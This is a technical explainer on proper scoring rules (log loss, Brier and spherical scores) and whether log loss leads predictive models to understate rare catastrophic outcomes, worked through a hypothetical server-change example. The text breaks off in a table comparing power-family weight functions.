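# Proper scoring rules and the underweighting of rare catastrophic outcomes in predictive models

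## What is a proper scoring rule, and when is it local?

A scoring rule is a function that assigns a loss to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Weather services use scoring rules to compare forecasters, economists use them to encourage experts to report their beliefs honestly, and machine-learning engineers minimize them when training models. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". I. J. Good published the logarithmic score in 1952, and John McCarthy stated the general condition in 1956. Winkler and Murphy introduced the word "proper" in 1968, according to *Local proper scoring rules of order two* (Ehm and Gneiting, 2012).

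Most predictive models in AI now learn by minimising a scoring rule called log loss, which depends only on the probability the model gave to what happened. But some outcomes matter far more than others, and the worst may be very rare. Log loss might therefore let models put too little probability on rare disasters, and a rule that depends on the whole forecast might prevent this.

### Forecasts, losses and propriety

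Suppose a software agent is about to change the settings on a company's servers. The change works with probability 0.90 (routine success). With probability 0.099 it fails and an engineer reverses it (routine failure). With probability 0.001 it destroys the company's data (catastrophe). A forecast is a list of probabilities, one for each outcome, that add up to one. Write p for the true list, here (0.90, 0.099, 0.001), and q for the forecast. A scoring rule S(q, i) gives the loss of forecast q when outcome i happens, and the expected loss is the average over what might happen:

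Σ pᵢ S(q, i)

The rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected loss than q = p, whatever p is. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected loss. The excess loss of a forecast is its expected loss minus that of the true distribution, so under a strictly proper rule it is zero for the true distribution and positive for every other forecast. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards to maximise, while most of the newer literature treats them as losses to minimise.

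Some natural-looking scoring rules are not proper. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give the example of absolute loss, which is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome coded as 0 or 1. If the servers have a 0.001 probability of suffering a catastrophe, a forecast of q has expected loss 0.001(1 − q) + 0.999q = 0.001 + 0.998q, which is lowest at q = 0. A model trained with this loss would learn to assign catastrophe a probability of zero, even with unlimited data.

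Log loss does not have this defect. It is S(q, i) = −ln qᵢ, so the true forecast has a loss of 0.105 after a success, 2.31 after a routine failure and 6.91 after a catastrophe. Its strict propriety follows from the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1:

excess loss = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) = −Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≥ −Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = 0

Equality requires qᵢ = pᵢ for every outcome. This excess loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The expected loss from forecasting the true probabilities, about 0.331 in the server example, is the entropy, and no forecast has a lower expected loss. For a model that makes a different forecast for each input, *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) gives the same identity averaged over inputs. The minimum is then at the truth only if the model can represent the truth.

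The Brier score is the sum of squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome coded as 0s and 1s. Multiplied out, it is S(q, i) = 1 − 2qᵢ + Σ qⱼ². Taking the average and completing the square gives

expected loss = 1 − 2Σ pᵢqᵢ + Σ qᵢ² = (1 − Σ pᵢ²) + Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²

The first bracket does not depend on the forecast, so the excess loss is the squared distance between the two lists of probabilities (Dawid, Musio and Ventura, 2014, *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*). It is zero only when q = p. Both rules are in everyday use on forecasting sites. Good Judgment Open scores its members with the Brier score, and Metaculus uses log scores.

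Strictly proper scoring rules all give the true distribution the best expected score, but they can rank wrong forecasts differently. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) shows this with outcomes drawn from a standard normal distribution and two wrong forecasts, one too wide and the other too narrow by the same factor. Log loss ranks the wide forecast higher. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which applies the Brier score at every threshold, ranks the narrow one higher, and a third strictly proper rule, the spherical score, ranks them equally. Trained models are always somewhat wrong, so the choice among proper rules can matter for them.

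### Why log loss is the only local proper rule

A scoring rule is local if it depends on the forecast only through the probability given to the realised outcome. Log loss is local because −ln qᵢ uses only qᵢ, the probability given to the realised outcome i. The Brier score is non-local because its term Σ qⱼ² also depends on how the forecast distributed probability among the outcomes that did not occur.

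With three or more outcomes, log loss is the only strictly proper rule that is also local. More precisely, Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces*, state that such a rule must have the form a(i) − λ ln qᵢ, where λ is a positive constant and a(i) may depend on the outcome but not on the forecast. They credit the result to Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*.

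The proof is short if the loss is a smooth function f(qᵢ). The forecaster wants to minimise Σ pᵢ f(qᵢ) while keeping Σ qᵢ = 1. At the minimum, moving a sliver of probability from one outcome to another cannot change the expected loss to first order, since otherwise the move, or its reverse, would lower it. So pᵢ f′(qᵢ) must have the same value for every outcome (the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint). Propriety puts the minimum at q = p, and therefore

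pᵢ f′(pᵢ) = pⱼ f′(pⱼ) for every pair of outcomes i and j

This must hold for every possible true distribution. If two probabilities x and y add up to less than one, a third outcome can have the remaining probability, so some distribution contains both and x f′(x) = y f′(y). If they add up to one or more, we can choose a z small enough that x + z and y + z are both less than one, which gives x f′(x) = z f′(z) = y f′(y). So x f′(x) equals a constant, −λ, for all x between 0 and 1. Then f′(x) = −λ/x, and integrating gives f(x) = −λ ln x plus a constant.

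Letting f differ between outcomes changes only that constant. A designer could add 1,000 to the loss whenever the servers lose their data, and the rule would stay local and proper. The addition would also have no effect on training, because it doesn't depend on the forecast.

McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* credits the theorem to an earlier paper about marking students' tests, *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (Shuford, Albert and Massengill, 1966). McCutcheon also shows that the smoothness assumption is unnecessary.

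The argument fails when there are only two outcomes, because no third outcome can absorb a remainder. The condition reduces to x f′(x) = (1 − x) f′(1 − x), which many functions satisfy. For example, the two-outcome Brier score is f(x) = 2(1 − x)², so x f′(x) = −4x(1 − x), which is unchanged when x and 1 − x are swapped. McCutcheon even constructs a strictly proper two-outcome rule that jumps at one third and two thirds. Every two-outcome rule is local because the probability of the realised outcome determines the whole forecast.

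This narrows the cases in which locality could do harm. A safety monitor that outputs a single probability of harm has only two outcomes to predict, harmful or not, so if it understates the danger, the locality of log loss cannot be the cause.

Statisticians also use "local" more broadly. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry let the loss depend on the probabilities of outcomes designated as neighbours of the realised one. For continuous outcomes, Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, let the loss depend on derivatives of the forecast density at the realised value. They find proper rules of this kind for every even order of derivative and for no odd order.

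### What the models predict

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a message, and gives a probability to each label on a fixed list. Its training data pair inputs with correct labels, and log loss, which engineers usually call cross-entropy, is the standard objective. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) names strict propriety as the property that justifies this choice. (The paper calls its own loss "non-local" in an unrelated sense: the loss on one training example depends on the model's outputs for other examples.)

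Given the text so far, a next-token language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. A world model predicts what an environment will do next, often given an action, such as the next reading of a robot's sensors or the state of the servers after a command. Log loss is common for world models too, sometimes implicitly. A model that outputs one number and trains on squared error is minimising the log loss of a bell curve of fixed width centred on that number.

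Diffusion models, which generate images and video by turning noise into data step by step, are the main exception. They are based on score matching, which Waghmare and Ziegel identify with minimising the Hyvärinen score, a rule that uses the first and second derivatives of the log density. Such rules are useful in practice because they work even when nobody can compute the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, a point that *Generalised Score Matching on Convex Domains* (2026) repeats.

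Locality is a large part of the reason for using log loss with language models. The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, identifies locality as the property that allows this split. McCutcheon makes the same point with a knockout tournament of 64 players, which can unfold in 2⁶³ ways. The log loss of a forecast for the whole tournament is the sum of the losses on the 63 matches that took place, whereas computing the Brier score requires a probability for every one of the 2⁶³ possibilities.

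The Brier and spherical scores can be applied to a language model one token at a time, because the model already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. The total is still strictly proper, because correct probabilities at every step give correct probabilities for the whole text. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) used this method to train translation and summarisation models and to fine-tune two existing language models, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B.

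Such a total is still a different rule from the Brier score of the whole sequence, and the two can rank forecasters differently. In McCutcheon's example, one forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in both New York and Tokyo, while another gives it 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. Both treat the cities as independent, and it rains in both. Adding up the Brier scores city by city gives 1.00 for the first forecaster and 0.97 for the second, so the second wins with the lower score. Scoring the four joint outcomes at once gives 0.75 and 0.84, so the first wins. Under log loss, both methods rank the forecasters the same way.

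### The worry about rare catastrophes

*Proper Scoring Rules* leaves open the question of what the best reasons are to use a proper rule other than log loss when a forecast's probabilities already add up to one. Rare catastrophes may be one such reason.

Return to the servers and compare three forecasts that agree on success and divide the remaining tenth differently.

| Forecast | Success | Routine failure | Catastrophe | Log loss after a success | Brier score after a success |
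|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.0198 |
| Catastrophe understated 100-fold | 0.90 | 0.09999 | 0.00001 | 0.105 | 0.0200 |
| Even split | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.0150 |

Nine observations in ten are successes, and on those a forecaster who estimates the danger correctly gets the same log loss as one who is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

In its strongest form, the worry is that a model could have an excellent average log loss and still be badly wrong about the probability of catastrophe, the number a cautious operator most needs. Developers train models mostly on records of successes. After a success, log loss depends only on the probability the model gave to success, not on how it divided the rest among kinds of failure. Only failures inform that division, and almost all of them are routine. After a routine failure, the loss would have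 been lower if the model had moved probability from "catastrophe" to "routine failure". Only an actual catastrophe has the opposite effect. In the server example that happens once in a thousand attempts, and many real data sets contain no catastrophes at all. Under a non-local rule, the score after each success would also depend on how the forecast had divided the remaining probability.

The last column of the table shows a drawback of that remedy. After a success, the Brier score separates the three forecasts, but it gives the lowest loss to the even split, which overstates the probability of catastrophe fifty-fold. This happens because the term Σ qⱼ² is smallest when the probability not assigned to success is spread evenly, whether or not that spread is correct.

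McCutcheon uses a similar case to defend locality. Someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. For "tails, then a six" and "tails, then another number", Amy says 0.1 and 0.2, while Beatrice says 0.15 for each. The coin lands heads. The Brier score is 0.14 for Amy and 0.135 for Beatrice, so Amy is rated less accurate because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled. Bernardo defended locality for a similar reason. He argued that in judging a scientist's final conclusions, only the probability placed close to the true value should count.

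These arguments concern the score after a single outcome. A successful change to the servers is no evidence of how likely each kind of failure was, so a rule that scores forecasts differently on that point must do so on some basis other than the facts. Training, however, minimises the average loss over many outcomes, including any catastrophes, and the expected log loss in the server example is lowest when the forecast gives catastrophe a probability of exactly 0.001.

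## Does log loss reward a forecaster for understating a rare catastrophe?

Under ideal conditions, log loss does not reward a forecaster for understating a rare catastrophe. Suppose a developer has unlimited records of server changes, a model that can express any forecast, and a training method that always finds the lowest average loss. If locality alone caused models to understate catastrophes, this model would understate them too.

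### The cost of understating by a factor of a thousand

The table compares the log loss of the true forecast, (0.90, 0.099, 0.001), with that of a forecast that lowers the probability of catastrophe to 0.000001 and adds the difference to routine failure. Losses are in nats, the unit of log loss when logarithms are natural.

| Outcome | Times per 1,000 attempts | Loss of true forecast | Loss of understated forecast | Total difference |
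|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 900 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0 |
| Routine failure | 99 | 2.313 | 2.303 | −0.99 |
| Catastrophe | 1 | 6.908 | 13.816 | +6.91 |

Over 1,000 attempts, the understated forecast does worse by 5.9 nats, or about 0.0059 nats per attempt. It does better on 99 of every 100 failures, which is why the worry seems plausible, but it gains only 0.01 nats on each of those and loses about 690 times as much on the remaining one.

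A milder understatement, such as halving the probability of catastrophe, also raises expected log loss, by about 0.0002 nats per attempt. A more extreme one raises it further. Moving all 0.001 of catastrophe's probability to routine failure would lower the loss on each routine failure by only ln(0.1/0.099), or about 0.01 nats, while the loss when a catastrophe occurs, −ln q, grows without limit as its forecast probability q approaches zero.

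Du notes that log loss also describes how fast a gambler's fortune grows if the gambler bets everything each time, dividing the money among the outcomes in proportion to their forecast probabilities. Suppose a bookmaker offers fair odds based on the true probabilities, and a gambler uses the understated forecast. A success leaves the gambler's wealth unchanged, a routine failure adds about 1%, and a catastrophe destroys 99.9% of it. Ninety-nine routine failures multiply the wealth by 2.7, but the one catastrophe reduces it to about 0.27% of the original stake.

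*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends log loss to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. Log loss gives experts a reason to think hard before calling an event nearly impossible.

### Why a local score does not give a local gradient

After a success, the log loss depends only on the probability the model gave to success, but training on that success also changes the probabilities the model gives to the other outcomes. The worry therefore rests partly on a mistaken claim, that a model learns nothing about the other outcomes from a success.

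A neural network classifier usually produces one number for each outcome, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

qⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Because of this division, raising one logit lowers the probability of every other outcome. When outcome i happens, the log loss is −zᵢ + ln Σₖ exp(zₖ). Its derivative with respect to the logit zⱼ is

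qⱼ − yⱼ

where yⱼ is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for all others. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this as the difference between the probability the model assigned and what actually happened. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each logit by a small multiple of this difference, in the direction that lowers the loss.

A success raises the logit for success and lowers the other two. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) points out that each wrong answer moves away in proportion to its current probability. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, treats these changes as forces. The developer deliberately applies the upward force on the correct label, while the downward forces arise because probabilities must sum to one.

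Frequent successes do not, on average, drive the predicted probability of catastrophe to zero, because each success pushes it down only slightly when it is already small, while an actual catastrophe pushes it up strongly. If the model gives catastrophe its true probability of 0.001, then 999 attempts out of 1,000 push its logit down by 0.001 each (in units of the step size), and one pushes it up by 0.999, so the totals are equal. If the model gives it 0.000001 instead, the downward pushes total only 0.000999, while the upward push is 0.999999, so the logit rises. On average, the derivative for each outcome is qⱼ − pⱼ, the true probability minus the forecast, so the pushes balance only when the two are equal.

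Successes also affect how the model divides the remaining probability between routine failure and catastrophe. At the true forecast, each success lowers the logit for routine failure by 0.099 and the logit for catastrophe by only 0.001, so the predicted probability of catastrophe rises relative to that of routine failure. Over 1,000 attempts, the successes raise the catastrophe logit by 88.2 relative to the routine-failure logit, the routine failures lower it by 89.3, and the single catastrophe raises it by 1.1, for a total of zero. The shift after a success is a by-product of how softmax represents probabilities, not evidence about catastrophes, since it would be the same if routine failures were much rarer than the model believed.

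A language model has no single logit for catastrophe, because many different texts could describe or cause one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) gives an argument that covers such cases. If we multiply the model's probability for each outcome in a set A by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one, the derivative of the expected log loss with respect to s, at s = 1, is q(A) − p(A), where q(A) is the model's total probability for the set and p(A) is the true total. If the totals differ, some other value of s lowers the loss, so the model isn't at a minimum.

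In the server example, the best correction factor for the understated forecast is 1,001, which cuts the excess loss from 0.0059 nats to about 0.0000045. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) used a similar one-parameter correction to make a language model match a chosen statistic of real text while improving its log loss.

The argument assumes the model can make the correction, but a single overall correction guarantees only that the average is right. Kalai and colleagues compare this with a weather forecaster whose average probability of rain matches the fraction of rainy days. That forecaster could still be too confident on some days and too cautious on others. Likewise, a model could assign the right probability to catastrophe on average while underestimating it for the most dangerous commands. A fully flexible model would correct those errors too, because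 the same argument applies to each kind of command separately.

### What the Brier score adds after a success

As the previous section showed, the Brier score after a success is lowest when the forecast splits the remaining tenth evenly. This sensitivity to the split does not help a developer learn the true failure probabilities. If a second company had the two probabilities reversed, with catastrophe at 0.099 and routine failure at 0.001, any given forecast would receive the same Brier score after a success at either company, so no number of successes scored this way could show a developer which company the model was working for.

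This is because, after a success, the split affects the Brier score only through Σ qⱼ², which depends on the forecast alone. Du separates such terms from those that involve the outcome, and objects that a non-local score may depend largely on outcomes that did not occur.

Only the scores on failed changes offset this preference for even splits. Over 1,000 attempts, a forecast of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) gains 4.32 points relative to the true forecast on the 900 successes and another 0.10 on the catastrophe, but loses 9.23 on the 99 routine failures. The true forecast therefore scores 4.80 points better overall, as strict propriety requires.

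Philosophers have debated a related oddity, in which learning something true can worsen a forecaster's Brier score. Suppose an engineer, unsure how a change went, gives success a probability of 0.1 and ordinary failure and catastrophe 0.45 each. The engineer then learns that the data are intact, which rules out catastrophe, and raises the other two probabilities in proportion, to about 0.18 and 0.82. If the change succeeded, the engineer is now closer to the truth. Log loss falls from 2.30 to 1.70, but the Brier score rises from 1.22 to 1.34 because the remaining error is concentrated on one outcome.

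Fallis and Lewis (2016) argued that the Brier score is a poor measure of accuracy, based on the principle that eliminating a falsehood should improve a person's beliefs. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, calls their conclusions somewhat hasty. *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* objects that their argument ignores that some false hypotheses are closer to the truth than others. This objection supports rules that take distance from the truth into account, but it doesn't defend the ordinary Brier score, which treats catastrophe and routine failure as equally far from success.

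The Brier score can also make it harder for a network to learn from a catastrophe. Its derivative with respect to a softmax logit is

2qⱼ[(qⱼ − yⱼ) − Σₖ qₖ(qₖ − yₖ)]

The factor qⱼ at the front makes the Brier score's push on the logit tiny when the forecast probability is near zero. If a catastrophe happens when the understated forecast gave it a probability of 0.000001, log loss pushes its logit up by almost 1, whereas the Brier score pushes it up by about 0.0000036. This difference could matter a great deal when training is limited, but it wouldn't matter with unlimited training, because both rules are minimized by the same forecast.

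Experiments with language models are consistent with this. When Shao and colleagues trained models from scratch on three data sets, the models trained with log loss learned fastest and performed best on all three, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then the Brier score. They suggest that the larger early gradients of log loss may be one reason, though they also used training settings that earlier researchers had chosen for log loss. They measured the quality of the generated text, not the accuracy of the probabilities assigned to rare events, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about catastrophes.

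### Why all strictly proper rules agree in the ideal case

The server example is one case of a general result. Suppose a data set contains n attempts and outcome i happened nᵢ times, so that its observed frequency is fᵢ = nᵢ/n. For a single forecast q, the order of the attempts makes no difference, and the total loss depends on the data only through the counts:

total loss = Σ nᵢ S(q, i) = n Σ fᵢ S(q, i)

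The last sum is the expected loss that q would have if f were the true distribution. By definition, a strictly proper rule makes that expected loss lowest only when q = f. So log loss, the Brier score, the spherical score and every other strictly proper rule, local or not, lead to the same forecast, the observed frequencies. Dawid and colleagues start from the same identity to develop a general theory of estimation with scoring rules.

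If 10,000 attempts include 11 catastrophes, for example, a forecast of 0.0011 gets the best average score under every strictly proper rule. If they include none, a forecast of zero does. (A softmax output can't reach zero exactly, but further training keeps bringing it closer.) Using a rule that scores the whole forecast doesn't make up for catastrophes missing from the data.

The proof doesn't require the outcomes to have an order or distances between them. It also extends to models that make a different forecast for each input. If the model can set each forecast independently, the total loss is a sum of separate losses, one for each input, and forecasting the observed frequencies for an input minimises that input's loss. As the data grow, those frequencies approach the true probabilities.

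A less flexible model may be unable to match the frequencies, and different rules may then lead to different forecasts. *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules* (2013) notes that rules always give the same estimate if their scores are linearly related, but log loss and the Brier score are not.

Even so, a model can understate danger because of its own limits rather than the scoring rule. Suppose 1% of commands have a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe and the rest are harmless, but the model can't tell them apart. It must give every command the same forecast, and any strictly proper rule will lead it to the overall frequency of 0.001. That is one hundredth of the true risk for the dangerous commands. Correcting the error requires a model that can distinguish the commands, or input that reveals the difference.

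### How real training differs

Any remaining concern must therefore come from non-ideal conditions. In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) attribute the errors in real forecasts to imperfect models and changes in the world after training, among other causes. Waghmare and Ziegel note that each strictly proper rule also has its own biases when data are limited.

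Incomplete training can also leave errors. A neural network's parameters affect its forecasts for many inputs, so learning from one example changes the forecasts for others. When Ren trained a network on handwritten digits, a training step on an image of a "4" also made the network more likely to label a "9" as a "4", but hardly affected its forecast for a "0". These side effects built up over many steps and faded only as training neared completion. A server model could similarly learn from thousands of safe commands that a dangerous command resembling them is safe too, and this error could remain because developers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum.

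They may also have little reason to continue. The true forecast has an expected log loss of 0.331 nats, and understating catastrophe by a factor of a thousand raises that by less than 2%. Even that penalty shows up only if the data contain a catastrophe. A set of 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of containing none, and in that case the understated forecast would have a lower total log loss than the true one.

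## How heavily do different scoring rules penalise a wrong small probability?

Real models keep some errors, and strictly proper rules that agree on the best forecast can rank those errors differently.

### Two imperfect forecasts

Suppose a developer must choose between two models of the server changes. Forecast F1 is the understated forecast from the previous section, which gives catastrophe a thousandth of its true probability. F2 gives catastrophe the right probability but puts success two percentage points too low and routine failure two points too high. The table shows the excess loss of each forecast under log loss, the Brier score and the spherical score, −qᵢ/√(Σ qⱼ²).

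| Forecast | Success | Routine failure | Catastrophe | Excess log loss | Excess Brier score | Excess spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.099999 | 0.000001 | 0.0059 | 0.000002 | 0.000001 |
| F2 | 0.88 | 0.119 | 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |

Log loss, a local rule, ranks F2 above F1 because it penalises F1 for missing the catastrophe. The Brier and spherical scores, which are non-local, barely penalise F1 for this and rank it above F2. Under the Brier score, F2 has 400 times the excess loss of F1. These rankings are the reverse of what the concern about locality would lead one to expect.

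The Brier score adds up squared errors, and a small probability leaves no room for a large error below it. Lowering catastrophe from 0.001 all the way to zero adds only 0.000001 to the sum for that outcome. Under log loss, the excess from small errors is approximately

Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / (2pᵢ)

Because of the division by pᵢ, the penalty for an error of a given size is 900 times as large for catastrophe as for success. When a forecast falls far below the true probability, as F1 does, the actual penalty is even larger than this approximation.

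Log loss can still favour a forecast that understates the probability of catastrophe. The error in F2 adds about as much loss as understating that probability 19-fold, so a forecast that understated it only tenfold would rank above F2. If the error in F2 grew from two percentage points to four, its excess loss would rise to 0.0073 and F1 would rank above it. A developer who picks the model with the best average log loss could therefore pick one that greatly understates the risk of catastrophe.

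The rules differ in how they weight errors at different probability levels, and locality does not explain the difference. When a monitor forecasts only whether a catastrophe will happen, every rule is local. Yet if it gives 0.000001 when the true probability is 0.001, its excess is again 0.0059 under log loss and 0.000002 under the Brier score.

### Scoring rules as averages over decisions

The decisions people base on a two-outcome forecast give that importance its practical meaning. Suppose an operator can spend $100 to back up the servers before each change, and the backup prevents a $1,000,000 loss if a catastrophe happens. The backup is worth buying when the probability of catastrophe is above 100/1,000,000, or 0.0001. In general, the threshold t is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents.

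At the true probability of 0.001, going without a backup costs $1,000 per change on average, so the backup saves $900. An operator who relies on F1 skips the backup because the forecast of 0.000001 is below the threshold. An operator with a forecast of 0.0005 underestimates the risk by half but still buys the backup, so they lose nothing from the error.

Now imagine many operators with different thresholds, and measure money as a fraction of the preventable loss. Only those whose threshold lies between the forecast q and the true probability p make the wrong choice, and each loses |p − t| on average. If w(t) is the weight on operators with threshold t, their total loss is

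excess loss = ∫ |p − t| w(t) dt, taken over all t between q and p

This is zero when q = p and never negative, so any such weighting gives a proper rule. If the catastrophe happens, the penalty for a single forecast is ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt from q to 1, which covers the precautions that operators should have taken. If it does not happen, the penalty is ∫ t w(t) dt from 0 to q, which covers the precautions they wasted.

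Conversely, essentially every proper two-outcome rule is an average of this kind, with its own weight function. In *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) trace this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill and to the statistician Leonard Savage. They credit its most general form to Schervish (1989), *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, whose method for comparing forecasters covers all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions. The philosopher Levinstein uses the theorem to explain why a proper rule is a sensible measure of inaccuracy. People do not know which decisions their beliefs will guide, so they can judge a belief by its average loss over the decisions it might guide.

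The Brier score has a constant weight, equal to 4 as defined here, so a precaution that costs half the potential loss counts as much as one that costs a ten-thousandth of it. Only 0.1% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.001. Operators with higher thresholds should skip the precaution whether the probability of catastrophe is 0.001 or 0.000001. If precautions really were that expensive, it would be right to disregard the error in F1, as the Brier score does.

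Log loss has the weight function

w(t) = 1 / (t(1 − t))

which is close to 1/t when t is small. The total weight on thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.001 is then about ln 10, or 2.3, and so is the total between 0.00001 and 0.0001. Each factor of ten counts equally, however far down the scale it lies. Cheap precautions against large losses are common (backups, second signatures, test runs), which makes this a more natural weighting for catastrophes than the uniform one.

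Buja and colleagues see a drawback in it. The weight of log loss is infinite near both zero and one, so fitting a model with it relies heavily on extreme probabilities. A linear model, which cannot be right everywhere, may end up making poor decisions at both ends of the scale as a result. Buja and colleagues recommend "tailoring" the rule by concentrating its weight around the threshold that matters, using functions of the form

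w(t) = t^(a−1) (1 − t)^(b−1)

with a/(a + b) equal to that threshold. For the $100 backup, a = 2 and b = 19,998 would do. Increasing both numbers in proportion narrows the peak, until in the limit only one decision counts and the rule is no longer strictly proper.

They expect tailoring to help mainly with models that are too simple for the data, and to help flexible ones little. Tailoring also ties the model to one decision. With the weight function for the $100 backup, a forecast of 0.01 for a true risk of 0.5 has almost no excess loss, because it leads to the correct choice about the backup. That forecast would still mislead anyone deciding whether to make the change at all. Tailoring therefore suits a component with one fixed threshold, such as a guardrail, better than a general-purpose model.

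### Tenfold too low and tenfold too high

The weight function also shows whether a rule penalises understatement more than overstatement. When p is small, integrating |p − t|/t gives the excess log loss of a forecast that is wrong by a factor m:

understated, q = p/m: p(ln m − 1 + 1/m)

overstated, q = mp: p(m − 1 − ln m)

| Factor m | Understated by m | Overstated by m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19p | 0.31p |
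| 10 | 1.40p | 6.70p |
| 100 | 3.62p | 94.4p |

Log loss penalises a forecast that is ten times too low about a fifth as much as one that is ten times too high. If the true probability of catastrophe from the server changes is 0.001, one model might put it at 0.0001 and another at 0.01. A developer who chooses between them by log loss will pick the model that understates the danger, though many operators would prefer the one that overstates it.

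An operator who relies on the low forecast, p/10, wrongly skips precautions that cost between p/10 and p. Each would have prevented an expected loss of p, so skipping it wastes at most 0.9p. An operator who relies on the high forecast, 10p, may pay up to 10p to avoid the same expected loss, and so waste up to 9p. Log loss gives both ranges of thresholds the same total weight, but the mistakes in the upper range are larger.

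The Brier score penalises overstating a small probability more heavily than understating it by the same factor. For errors of a factor m, the ratio of the two penalties is m², so for tenfold errors it is 100, compared with 4.8 for log loss. Replacing log loss with the Brier score would weaken the penalty for understating danger, both in absolute terms and relative to the penalty for exaggerating it.

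These comparisons hold the true probability fixed, but the penalty changes if the truth and the forecast are swapped. Treating a danger of 1 in 100 as 1 in 10,000 has an excess log loss of 0.036, while treating a danger of 1 in 10,000 as 1 in 100 has one of only 0.0095. Underestimating the larger danger is penalised more because that danger occurs more often. For the same reason, a forecaster who thinks the two probabilities equally likely should forecast their ordinary average, about 1 in 200, rather than the lower probability or the geometric midpoint of 1 in 1,000. The average gives the lowest expected loss under every strictly proper rule.

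The direction of the asymmetry also depends on whether errors are measured as factors or as differences. If the true probability is 0.001, forecasts of 0.0001 and 0.0019 are both wrong by 0.0009. Their excess log losses are 0.0014 and 0.00026, so log loss penalises the understatement over five times as heavily as the equal overstatement. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves the general result for two outcomes. When two forecasts have equal and opposite errors, log loss favours the more uncertain one, which for a rare event is the one that overstates its probability. The spherical score favours the more confident forecast, and the Brier score ranks them equally.

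Machete therefore recommends log loss for forecasts of drought in Britain, where understating the risk could leave water companies unprepared, and the spherical score for forecasts of extreme inflation, where overstating the risk could start a rush to buy. But a probability of 0.001 cannot be understated by more than 0.001, so an understatement and an overstatement of equal size must both be small. Errors of several orders of magnitude can be compared in both directions only by factor.

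Buchweitz and colleagues study such asymmetries in forecasts of counts and continuous quantities. One of their cases extends the factor comparison beyond small probabilities. Suppose the number of catastrophes in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events, with true mean λ and forecast mean μ. The excess log loss is

λ ln(λ/μ) − λ + μ

This is the same as the near-zero formula, but it is exact for any λ. Overstating the rate by a given factor is always penalised more than understating it by the same factor.

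For the spread of a bell curve, the preference is reversed. Log loss penalises halving the standard deviation (0.81 nats) more than doubling it (0.32 nats). An outcome more than three true standard deviations above the mean has a probability of 0.00135. The wide forecast, with the doubled standard deviation, puts it at 0.067, about 50 times too high, while the narrow one, with the halved standard deviation, puts it at about one in a billion, more than a million times too low. Du's example, in which log loss favoured the wide forecast and the CRPS the narrow one, fits a general pattern that Buchweitz and colleagues prove. Under the CRPS, the narrow forecast has the lower expected loss for every family of distributions that differ only in scale. Log loss favours the wide forecast for the normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, among others, but not for every family.

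The same tendency appears in real rankings. Among the leading teams in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, a collection of pandemic forecasts, those with flatter forecasts generally ranked at least as high under log loss as under the CRPS. One team ranked sixth under log loss but second under the CRPS.

### Rules with more weight near zero

A designer who wants to penalise understatement more can use a weight function that rises more steeply as the threshold t approaches zero. The simplest choice is the power family, w(t) = t^(−α), where a larger α puts more weight on small thresholds. The table gives the excess loss for tenfold errors.

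| α | Corresponding rule | Understated tenfold | Overstated tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier score, up to a constant | 0.405p² | 40.5p² |
| 1 | Log loss near zero | 1.40p | 6.70p |
| 1.5 | Symmetric case | 2.96√p | 2.96√p |
| 2 | Itakura-Saito loss | 6.70 | 1.40 |

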